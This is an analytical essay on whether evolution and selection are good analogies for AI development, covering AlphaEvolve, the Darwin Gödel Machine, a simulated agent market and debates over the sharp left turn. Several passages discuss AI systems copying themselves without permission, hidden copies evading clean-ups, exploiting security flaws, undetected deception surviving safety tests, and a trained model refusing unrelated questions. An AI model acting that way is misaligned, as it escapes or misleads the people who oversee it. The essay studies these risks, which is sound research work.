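Suppose 100 models would each answer 70 per cent of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 500 questions, their scores will typically differ from 70 per cent by about two points, and the highest will be about 75 per cent. The extra five points are due to chance, so a developer who picks the top scorer and reports that score overstates the model's ability. On a second test that played no part in the choice, the same model would score about 70 per cent.

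A new test corrects the estimate but doesn't undo the effects of earlier choices. Suppose half the candidates are sound and half have a flaw that never shows in the developers' safety test. The sound ones pass 80 per cent of the time, because the test sometimes flags harmless behaviour, while the flawed ones always pass. If each round starts from copies of the survivors, the ratio of flawed to sound candidates grows by a factor of 1.25 per round and reaches about nine to one after ten rounds. This doesn't require any model to have information about the test, but it does require the flaw to pass from one round to the next, which is more likely when developers modify an existing model than when they train a new one from random weights.

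### Evolving programs with a language model

Evolutionary search has become a practical way to improve programs, because a language model can now write the variants. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that begins with a working program, markers around the parts that may change, and a function that scores any version. The system then repeats the following steps:

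1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. It applies the model's edits to the parent and runs the new program.
4. It scores the result and adds promising programs to the database, which balances high scores against variety.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Applied repeatedly to blocks of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

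The matrix result also shows selection and gradient descent acting on different parts of a problem. The starting program already used Adam to search numerically for a multiplication method. AlphaEvolve kept this gradient-based search and changed the optimiser's settings, the initial values, the loss function and the noise over 15 successive mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that for many other problems the evolving programs were themselves search methods, which then looked for the mathematical object with little compute.

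Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and sped up one part of the code for Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent. The second change cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its variants, so the outer loop has slightly reduced the time needed to train the kind of model it relies on for variation.

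*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The language model inside each agent stayed fixed, and only the surrounding program of tools and instructions evolved. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The resulting child joined the archive if it could still edit code.

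The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Its improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing among them. Progress tapered off when the original agent made all the modifications, and was also worse when each new agent had to build on the latest one. The archive helped because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. Arthur uses a word puzzle to show why a search may need steps that bring no improvement. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, using only real words, can involve changing TEAL to TELL, which is no closer to the target, so a search that accepted only improvements would reject that step.

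Luck probably inflated the winning agent's score on the 50 tasks used for selection from Polyglot, a second coding test. The score on those tasks rose from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full test, the original agent again scored 14 per cent, but the winner scored only 30.7. Most of the gain was still real. The agent selected on SWE-bench, without using Polyglot, scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, double the original's score.

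In AlphaEvolve, fixed code decides which programs to build on. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) keeps this approach to look for matrices with as many ones as possible that avoid a forbidden pattern. Some later systems leave more of the search to the model. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent runs the search and a separate verifier scores the results. The agent can apply the selection rule of a classical evolutionary algorithm with a single query. The system periodically clears the agent's context, which saves money and helps it find new ideas. The agent may return to a low-scoring program because it has identified what went wrong, which makes the process closer to engineering than to natural selection.

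### Why these variations are not blind

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls language models "mutation operators", but adds that they have knowledge of the subject. They also receive the goal and the scores of earlier attempts, so their changes are not blind, unlike mutations in DNA.

Suppose one in a billion random edits would improve a program, compared with one in 1,000 of the edits a model proposes. Finding an improvement would then take about 30 bits of selection with random edits and about 10 with the model's proposals. The other 20 bits come from the model's training and its prompt, so SGD has supplied most of the information before the evolutionary search begins.

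The Darwin Gödel Machine shows this imbalance too. Its 80 choices of parent from a growing archive could supply only about 400 bits of information, even if every choice had been fully informative. A parent's test logs contain far more, and a model that can interpret them can use that information directly.

A comparison with FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, also suggests that the language model does more than supply random changes. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model and gained nothing from a larger one, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands and does better as the model improves. The quality of the model would hardly matter if it only supplied random changes. Better proposals can't explain the whole difference, though, because Novikov and colleagues also changed several other things, including the length of the programs and the information in the prompt.

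Blind search becomes less efficient with each extra dimension, but for this reason the same penalty doesn't carry over to these systems. Their weakness is that a model's biases affect which variants appear. An idea that the model never generates can't be scored, just as selection cannot favour a mutation that never occurs.

### The argument from market competition

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI systems would amount to natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out his reasoning. AI systems differ, some do better in the market, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks expects these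 circumstances to be absent once AI systems far surpass humans, so the most selfish and dominant systems would spread.

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels make a related argument. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without such control. They think that current work on AI agents could lead from breeder scenarios to ecosystem ones.

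### A market of twenty agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether market selection can change AI behaviour at all. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, using a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

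In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer, so they needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, they paid one unit per token and nothing for errors, so they could use at most 100 tokens to break even. In a third condition, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts learned the rules or received any feedback. The table gives averages over ten runs.

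| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The second market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed because agents that reasoned less also made more mistakes. Prompts in the final rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from a single ancestor.

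The random condition shows why such experiments need a control, because accuracy rose there without any selection. The model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to make them more thorough, or the rise could be chance, since there were only ten runs. In either case, the first market's accuracy ended well above 67 per cent, so Pilgrim and colleagues can attribute that result to selection, but they cannot attribute the increase in tokens to selection.

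Selection on one trait can clearly change another that nobody was paying for. But real customers would probably stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more worrying for work that customers cannot easily check, where a cheap but careless agent may stay in the market.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions for selection?

The prompts in the simulated market passed directly from parent to copy, and modified versions of an open model inherit nearly all its weights. But a new flagship model may start from random weights and inherit only data, code and methods from its predecessor. Boudry and Friederich add that developers borrow ideas from rivals and redesign whole systems at once, so a successful model's traits don't stay within one line of descent. This resembles cultural evolution more than genetic inheritance. A useful method can spread through an industry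 without the other traits of the model that introduced it.

Such copying doesn't rule out adaptation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that AI systems can inherit acquired traits and improve by design, which could make their evolution faster than biological evolution. But rapid progress in capability doesn't show that selfish traits persist between generations, which an argument for selfishness depends on.

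If five developers each release a model and all copy the most successful one, the choice supplies at most 2.3 bits of information. The winner is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on whatever customers reward. If only a fifth of that advantage passes to the next models, they gain about 0.23 standard deviations. With a few releases a year, this selection is very weak compared with the training of each model. Selection can be stronger among prompts, agent programs and modified open models, because thousands can compete at once, anyone can copy them in seconds, and little is lost when a variant fails.

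Developers decide most of the changes to AI models and which models to release. Boudry and Friederich compare this with domestication, and consider control over selection more important than control over variation. Dogs have undergone competitive selection for many generations, but breeders mostly selected for tameness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

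The token market is a difficult case for this argument because its population became useless at the job even though its designers set the payment rule and controlled every replacement. Selective breeding produces the traits selected for, along with any traits correlated with them.

Müller and colleagues object that control over open models is spread among hobbyists, competitors and criminals, which looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that thousands of farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and that varied goals make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one harmful direction. He adds that the Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of breeding, because humans chose its tests. Both replies are convincing but incomplete. Choosing a test gives less control than choosing a trait, because selection can favour anything that helps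 a system pass.

The disagreement over intelligence is harder to settle. Farmers bred animals for milk or wool, which did not help the animals escape, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpass human players and are no harder to control. This shows that ability in one field need not bring a desire for power, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that writes code and uses the internet could apply the same skills to the systems that restrain it.

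Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, also argue that breeders of AI can test only behaviour and may miss rare disasters. Suppose a model causes one serious failure in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none, so developers could hardly distinguish this model from a safe one or select against the failure. Boudry notes that deception is at a disadvantage because companies retrain models that deceive people, but this holds only for deception that the companies detect.

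Market selection can therefore shape AI traits, and already does wherever people copy popular prompts, agents and open models. But Lewontin's conditions alone don't imply that it will make AI selfish. Selfishness would also have to pass from one generation to the next and help systems spread, and developers would have to fail to remove it.

### When AI systems control their own copying

Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems copied themselves without human permission. Imperfect attempts to remove them would select for copies that evade removal. If each clean-up deleted 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of those that hide well, the ratio of hidden to ordinary copies would rise tenfold each time. Hidden copies that started as one in 10,000 would make up about half the survivors after four clean-ups. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control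 over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

Boudry supports measures against self-replicating AI but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. He also thinks current systems are far from this point. Müller and colleagues answer that, in experiments, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and have exploited security flaws to do so. They accept that this is not yet evolution, because copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions.

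Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until they can measure it. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, including how it copies and changes itself, as well as what the model can do. Useful measurements would include the share of copies made without a human decision, how closely they behave like their parents, and how much faster some variants spread than others.

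## Testing an argument from human evolution to AI training

The most influential argument from evolution to AI is about goals. It has three premises:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that helped our ancestors reproduce.
2. The people who resulted want other things, such as good food, sex and friendship. Once technology allowed it, many of them chose contraception.
3. SGD also shapes a mind by its results, without specifying what the mind should want.

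A network trained on one target may therefore learn to pursue a different one, and its developers may not find out until it has options it never had in training.

The second premise is about what people want, and hardly anyone chooses what to eat by estimating how it will affect their number of descendants. Some critics reject the premise because humans are an evolutionary success, with about 8 billion people alive compared with at most 300,000 chimpanzees, but population size doesn't measure what people want.

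*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains a better objection. A farmer breeds cows for milk by giving the best milkers more offspring. Nobody describes this as selecting for fitness and then says that the cows have failed to want it. If we describe natural selection as we describe the farmer's breeding, our ancestors evolved to find food, mates and allies and to avoid disease, and most people do want those things. This makes the mismatch look smaller, but some of it remains. For example, the taste for sugar that once led people to nourishing fruit now leads them to sweets that damage their health.

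### What a single precedent can establish

The weakest conclusion is that such a mismatch can happen. One example is enough to refute the assumption that selecting for a target always produces a mind that wants it.

One example is poor evidence for the stronger conclusion that the mismatch will happen in AI. Suppose someone has no idea how often such processes end in a mismatch and considers every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Seeing one mismatch raises the probability of another from 50 to 67 per cent. Even this small increase depends on treating human evolution and AI training as two cases of the same kind.

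The strongest conclusion is that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields while its alignment, the match between its goals and the ones its developers intended, fails to extend with them. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, called this the sharp left turn in 2022. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, quotes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting it. Failed predictions correct a false belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fitted the target during training and departs from it elsewhere. Humans reached the Moon without any selection for rocket engineering, and they used the same general intelligence to invent contraception.

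### The version Yudkowsky and Soares now defend

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the differences between evolution and SGD as much as on the similarities. They argue that our ancestors needed to look like good friends long before they were clever enough to know when they could safely lie. A small genome can't hold a complete guide to lying. Natural selection strongly favours simple solutions, and genes that build a real friend are a much simpler way to make a creature that looks like one.

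SGD can store an enormous number of conversational patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it too has some bias towards simplicity, but they think it "casts a far, far wider net". A network could therefore learn to behave like a friend in every situation that training covers without acquiring anything like friendship. They add that predicting human text is a different task from living with other people, as our ancestors had to, and that someone can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

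They also doubt that evolution itself would produce human values twice. A second run starting from jellyfish would almost certainly turn out differently, and many existing animals lack our scruples. Male lions, for example, kill other males' cubs. So they don't expect training AI agents in a simulated tribe to produce human kindness.

This version makes it more plausible that a network will learn something other than what its developers wanted. But the wider range of possible solutions also includes some that are closer to the intended goal. The genome couldn't represent the concept of reproductive fitness, which people worked out only recently, so selection favoured substitutes such as hunger and lust. A language model's training data includes a great deal about what people want from it, and training can connect its behaviour to those concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that understanding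 friendliness is not the same as being friendly. That is true, but the small size of the genome is still a reason to distrust predictions from human evolution in both directions.

They grant evolution one advantage. Natural selection may sometimes find deeper solutions because it compares entire ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the weights of a fixed architecture.

### Learning that dies with the animal

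Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human history jumped for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. The explanation has four steps:

1. Evolution changes the genome slightly in each generation, while every animal's brain learns throughout its life.
2. The animal dies, and what it learned dies with it. Only the small change in the genome remains.
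3. Humans began to pass some of their learning to the next generation through culture.
4. Learning could then accumulate at the speed of brains instead of the speed of genomes, so human abilities grew explosively although the brain itself hardly changed.

Pope estimates the size of the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion per generation. If one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

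This estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least one generation of selection. If a brain update instead stores one bit, and selection gains 600 bits per generation, the upper limit that Hledík and colleagues calculated for humans, then culture is only about 200 times as fast as selection. A 200-fold speed-up would still look like a jump on an evolutionary timescale.

AI training never had this gap, because each SGD step builds on the last. Developers tune their methods on small models and use most of their computation on one large run, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the starting conditions. New models often start from random weights, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing all the earlier work would bring only a modest gain.

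Pope argues that AI would repeat the human jump for the same reasons only if developers created an inner learner whose own training signal left out what they wanted, gave it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

Pope's separate reply to the argument about goals is that each person's brain learns afresh, from different experiences. A modern adult therefore corresponds to a new training run on new data, not to an ancestral human moved to a new environment. So the difference between ancestral and modern behaviour doesn't show how a finished model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

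This reply is correct about the levels, but it answers less of the argument than Pope suggests. Human evolution may be a bad example of a trained system going wrong after deployment and still be a good example of a selection process that failed to produce minds that pursue what it selected for. No generation of humans, ancestral or modern, had reproductive fitness as its main conscious goal.

Pope accepts that AI progress could be rapid, since AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data much faster than human scientists can. But he expects both processes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and easier to study in advance using existing systems.

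### How far the human case should change anyone's mind

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects first to the word "no" in Pope's title. He argues that people would surely worry less about AI if they learned that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that humans consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. The actual history, in which neither happened, must therefore be at least slightly worrying.

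Pope replies that the human jump is evidence for a general tendency of optimisation only if the jump would have been less likely without that tendency. Suppose we start by giving a 50 per cent chance to a general tendency that makes such jumps certain. If the jump had only a 10 per cent chance without this tendency, seeing it raises our estimate to 91 per cent. But if the arrival of culture alone gave the jump a 90 per cent chance, our estimate rises only to 53 per cent.

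The human case is evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but Pope may be right that it is almost worthless. If Mowshowitz's alternative history was nearly impossible, as Pope believes, ruling it out teaches us very little.

Mowshowitz's other objections are about AI. He argues that an inner learner could cause trouble even if nobody created it deliberately, and that it would only need to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, not a billion times stronger. He also thinks that AI systems doing AI research and choosing their own training data would closely resemble humans building a culture. Pope answers that his three conditions describe only a repeat of the human mechanism, not every way AI could go wrong. That answer is fair, but it means his argument removes only one of the reasons to expect a jump.

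The point about fresh training runs does not reassure Mowshowitz either, because if goals depend heavily on the details of each run, developers who keep training more capable models in new ways should expect new goals.

### What happened with culture

The calculation depends on how likely the jump was once culture arrived, and another critic of Pope thinks nobody knows. Animals had ways to pass on learning long before humans did. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers send chemical signals to their unborn offspring, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 per cent of the neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, which is a lot of brain to devote to imitation. If passing on more knowledge was such an easy way to gain an advantage, it should have evolved earlier.

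The critic suggests instead that early humans may have had plenty of capacity to pass on knowledge but lacked one discovery, perhaps symbolic language. After that discovery, ideas could spread from brain to brain and undergo their own selection. Such a process is more likely to start abruptly than one that depends on a gradual increase in the capacity to pass on knowledge. If so, a similar discovery might still lie ahead for AI.

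Others replied that without symbolic language an animal can't pass on much general knowledge, however well it imitates. Language would then be both the missing discovery and the wider channel, which would make the two accounts hard to separate. This objection gives us reason to doubt that Pope has found the cause, but it doesn't show that a general tendency exists. Suppose we are so unsure about culture that we put the chance of the jump without such a tendency at 50 per cent. Our probability that the tendency exists then rises from 50 per cent to 67.

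Byrnes thinks cumulative progress requires three things: generating and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. He thinks Pope leaves out the last two. Language models already transmit ideas extremely well, but without selection a culture would accumulate nonsense as readily as knowledge. Mathematicians can shut themselves in a building for a month and come out knowing more mathematics because they can judge which ideas make sense.

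In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that public AI models could not yet do this to any significant degree, and that no AI had independently proved a long-standing conjecture. AI systems have since proved several, so they can tell good mathematical ideas from bad ones. It remains unclear how well they can do this when no proof checker or experiment can settle the matter, and whether they permanently retain what they discover.

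### Where the genome belongs

Pope and Byrnes agree that SGD corresponds to learning within a lifetime. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the program that engineers write to train a model, the adult's way of thinking to the trained model, and evolution to the engineers.

According to Byrnes, the usual comparison with evolution has three parts. An outer search finds an inner algorithm. The search designs most of that algorithm, so people don't understand how it works. And the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search, just as a person can answer a question without several more generations of evolution. He expects general AI to lack at least one of these.

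His main reason is practical. Automatic search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run once on a large computer cluster, and its principles are simple enough for people to invent.

Language models don't fit this scheme well, because they acquire the ability to learn in context through SGD. Byrnes considered this ability in GPT-3, an early large language model, and doubted that it would be enough for general intelligence. His doubt is harder to defend now that models with fixed weights complete long tasks by reasoning in text. Buckman's pairing of weights with the genome may be better for arguments about in-context learning.

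Under Byrnes's scheme, the human precedent for training goals is the path from the brain's innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar or the approval of others, to an adult's values, rather than the path from fitness to human nature. This precedent also supports the weak conclusion, because rewards can shape people's values without becoming what they value. For example, many people know that heroin would strongly activate their brain's reward system and still don't want to take it.

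### Whether long reasoning restores the two levels

In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it receives any reward. A commenter on Pope's post asked whether this nearly meets Pope's three conditions, with the reasoning as the inner process and SGD as the outer one.

Another commenter gave two reasons for doubt. SGD can change a model's weights according to what its reasoning contained, which evolution can't do with an animal's experiences. The model also keeps what it learned in pretraining, including its knowledge of human values, rather than starting afresh with each problem.

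Even if we count every token as an update, a chain of 100,000 tokens is also about 12,000 times shorter than the 1.2 billion brain updates in Pope's estimate. Rewarding a successful line of reasoning makes it more likely, so SGD preserves part of what the inner process discovered. Training on long reasoning comes closest to meeting the condition about supervision. If the reward depends only on the final answer, honest and dishonest reasoning that reach the same answer receive the same reward.

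Byrnes isolates this condition in a story. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes it, the story replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up the starting conditions for humanity and then goes away for 100,000 years. The danger comes from Ev's absence, so the story would work equally well without generations, genomes or deaths.

An agent that works for months and keeps its own notes resembles the humans in the evolution analogy more than a model solving one problem does. Its knowledge accumulates in notes that gradient descent doesn't update and developers may not read. Pope's argument about ordinary training doesn't cover such an agent. How far the analogy applies to it depends on how much it learns between checks and what those checks can detect.

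### Evolving networks that then learn

Researchers can also build the two levels on purpose. Grimmer points out that engineers choose to start networks from random weights, so the success of such networks is not a fair test of whether minds need inborn structure. Midler and Vazquez (2026) instead evolved the starting weights in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint that eLife published with reviews.

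Each network in the population inherited a set of weights, trained briefly by backpropagation and then received a score for its performance. The best three became parents. Their offspring inherited the weights the parents had *before* training, with small random changes, so, as in animals, nothing a parent learned passed directly to its offspring.

The first task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and an ordinary genetic algorithm alone both produced networks that balanced it for all 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks lasted about five steps, no better than untrained ones. But they chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

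In the second task, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations of the combined method, the loss stayed flat or rose. But when Midler and Vazquez then trained the evolved networks fully, the networks needed 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The most evolved networks also learned to separate plants from animals and birds from fish at the same time, whereas ordinary networks learn to separate plants from animals first.

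If the result holds up, selection can make a network better at learning without making it better at the task. This supports treating evolution and learning as separate levels in any comparison. The result does not bear directly on goals, because the experiment measured only how quickly networks learned and what they did. Evolving the starting point also does not always speed up learning. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, networks grown from a compressed artificial genome performed better at first but then improved along the same path as randomly initialised ones.

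eLife's editors called the study useful and its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison that would show how much of the effect came from selection, and for evolution on several tasks instead of one. The other pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan had already studied evolution of this kind, and that later researchers had developed nearly the same algorithm. This reviewer also suspected that the results depended heavily on the amount of training in each generation. Perhaps evolution had only pushed the network's representations of different items apart, leaving gradient descent with an easier problem.

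The missing comparison matters because mutation alone might explain the faster learning. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and mutation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each generation. By a rough calculation, 4,000 generations of this noise alone would spread the weights to a standard deviation of about 0.6, roughly eleven times the original. Networks with larger starting weights can learn faster and in a different order. Midler and Vazquez could test this explanation by repeating the experiment with parents picked at random. If those networks learned just as quickly, selection would not be the cause.

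### Selective breeding as the comparison

Boudry and Friederich compared domestication to the way developers choose which models to release and copy. In 2026, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares applied a similar comparison to training itself, where developers choose rewards and data much as breeders choose traits and living conditions. Dogs are the encouraging example, since breeding has given them a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower stress levels than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. On this view, it makes little sense to complain that dogs don't want to maximise their fitness, because their breeders never wanted them to.

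This comparison fits training better than wild evolution does, but it also provides clear examples of badly chosen targets. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions an experiment that selected insects for small populations. The insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Suppose an aggressive hen lays one extra egg a week but causes each of eight neighbours to lay a quarter of an egg less. The breeder would still select her for her own high count, even though the coop would produce one egg fewer each week.

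The optimist replies that these breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for, and that developers can do better because they can give much denser feedback. Dense feedback rules out far more solutions, but it constrains the model only on the training data, and a reward for a finished task constrains it much less than a target for every token. SGD can also have side effects with no obvious parallel in dog breeding, such as emergent misalignment.

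Breeding is least useful for judging the strong conclusions, because no breed has become more capable than its breeders. The 2026 proposal concedes that dogs with superhuman intelligence might replace us with owners who suited them better. The history of dogs is good evidence that selection can produce friendly behaviour while the breeder stays in control, but it doesn't show what happens to that behaviour when control ends.

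### Using direct evidence instead

Another 2026 proposal is to stop using such comparisons altogether. The average death toll of past wars might help someone estimate the toll of the next one if they know nothing else about it, but it is useless once they know which countries will fight and with what weapons. Similarly, a broad comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, when nobody could study a capable trained model, but researchers can now train models in different ways and observe how they behave in new situations.

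This is plainly right for questions about existing models. If an experiment shows how a certain kind of training affects honesty, human evolution adds nothing. The hard case is the claim that present methods will fail once models become much more capable. Mowshowitz objects that tests on today's models can't refute this claim, since it is consistent with the methods working today.

Pope suggests picking one alignment technique and one advance in capability, then testing whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Repeating the test over several generations of models would show whether the interference is growing. Extrapolating that trend to much more capable systems may be wrong, as may extrapolating from human history, but the trend at least comes from AI systems. Researchers can still use evolution to get ideas for what to test.

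### A procedure, with two examples

Anyone who meets an argument from human evolution to AI can check it in four steps.

1. Name the property of evolution that produced the result. "Humans evolved" is too vague, whereas "selection acted only on behaviour" is something we can look for elsewhere.
2. Match the levels. Decide whether SGD stands for evolution or for learning within a lifetime, and keep to that choice for the whole argument.
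3. Check whether SGD has the property at that level.
4. Look for direct experiments on trained networks, and give them more weight than the comparison.

The first example is Byrnes's claim, in reply to CuriousApe11, that a model trained on a reward won't necessarily have that reward as its goal. The second is the claim that AI abilities will suddenly outrun alignment because human abilities outran the "goal" of evolution.

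| Step | A model need not want its reward | AI will jump because humans did |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Selection acts on behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour | Almost all learning dies with the learner until culture preserves it |
| Levels | The claim holds whether SGD stands for evolution or for lifetime learning | The lost learning happens within a lifetime, so its counterpart is SGD |
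| Does SGD share the property? | Yes, because the reward depends on what the model does and not on why | No, because each step starts from the weights that the last step produced |
| Direct experiments | Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded correct answers and got a character that refused other questions | OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation |
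| Result | **Passes** | **Fails** |

The first claim passes only in its weak form. It doesn't establish how likely a particular model is to want something other than its reward, or whether the difference would be harmful, since a model that cared about its users instead of its reward would also fit the claim.

The second claim fails as an argument from evolution, but its conclusion could still be true. The GPT-4 result is evidence that some abilities grow predictably with computation, but not that all of them do or that alignment keeps pace. AI systems could also cause a jump in a different way, by taking over AI research. An argument for this should rest on how much of that research AI systems already do and how much they speed it up.
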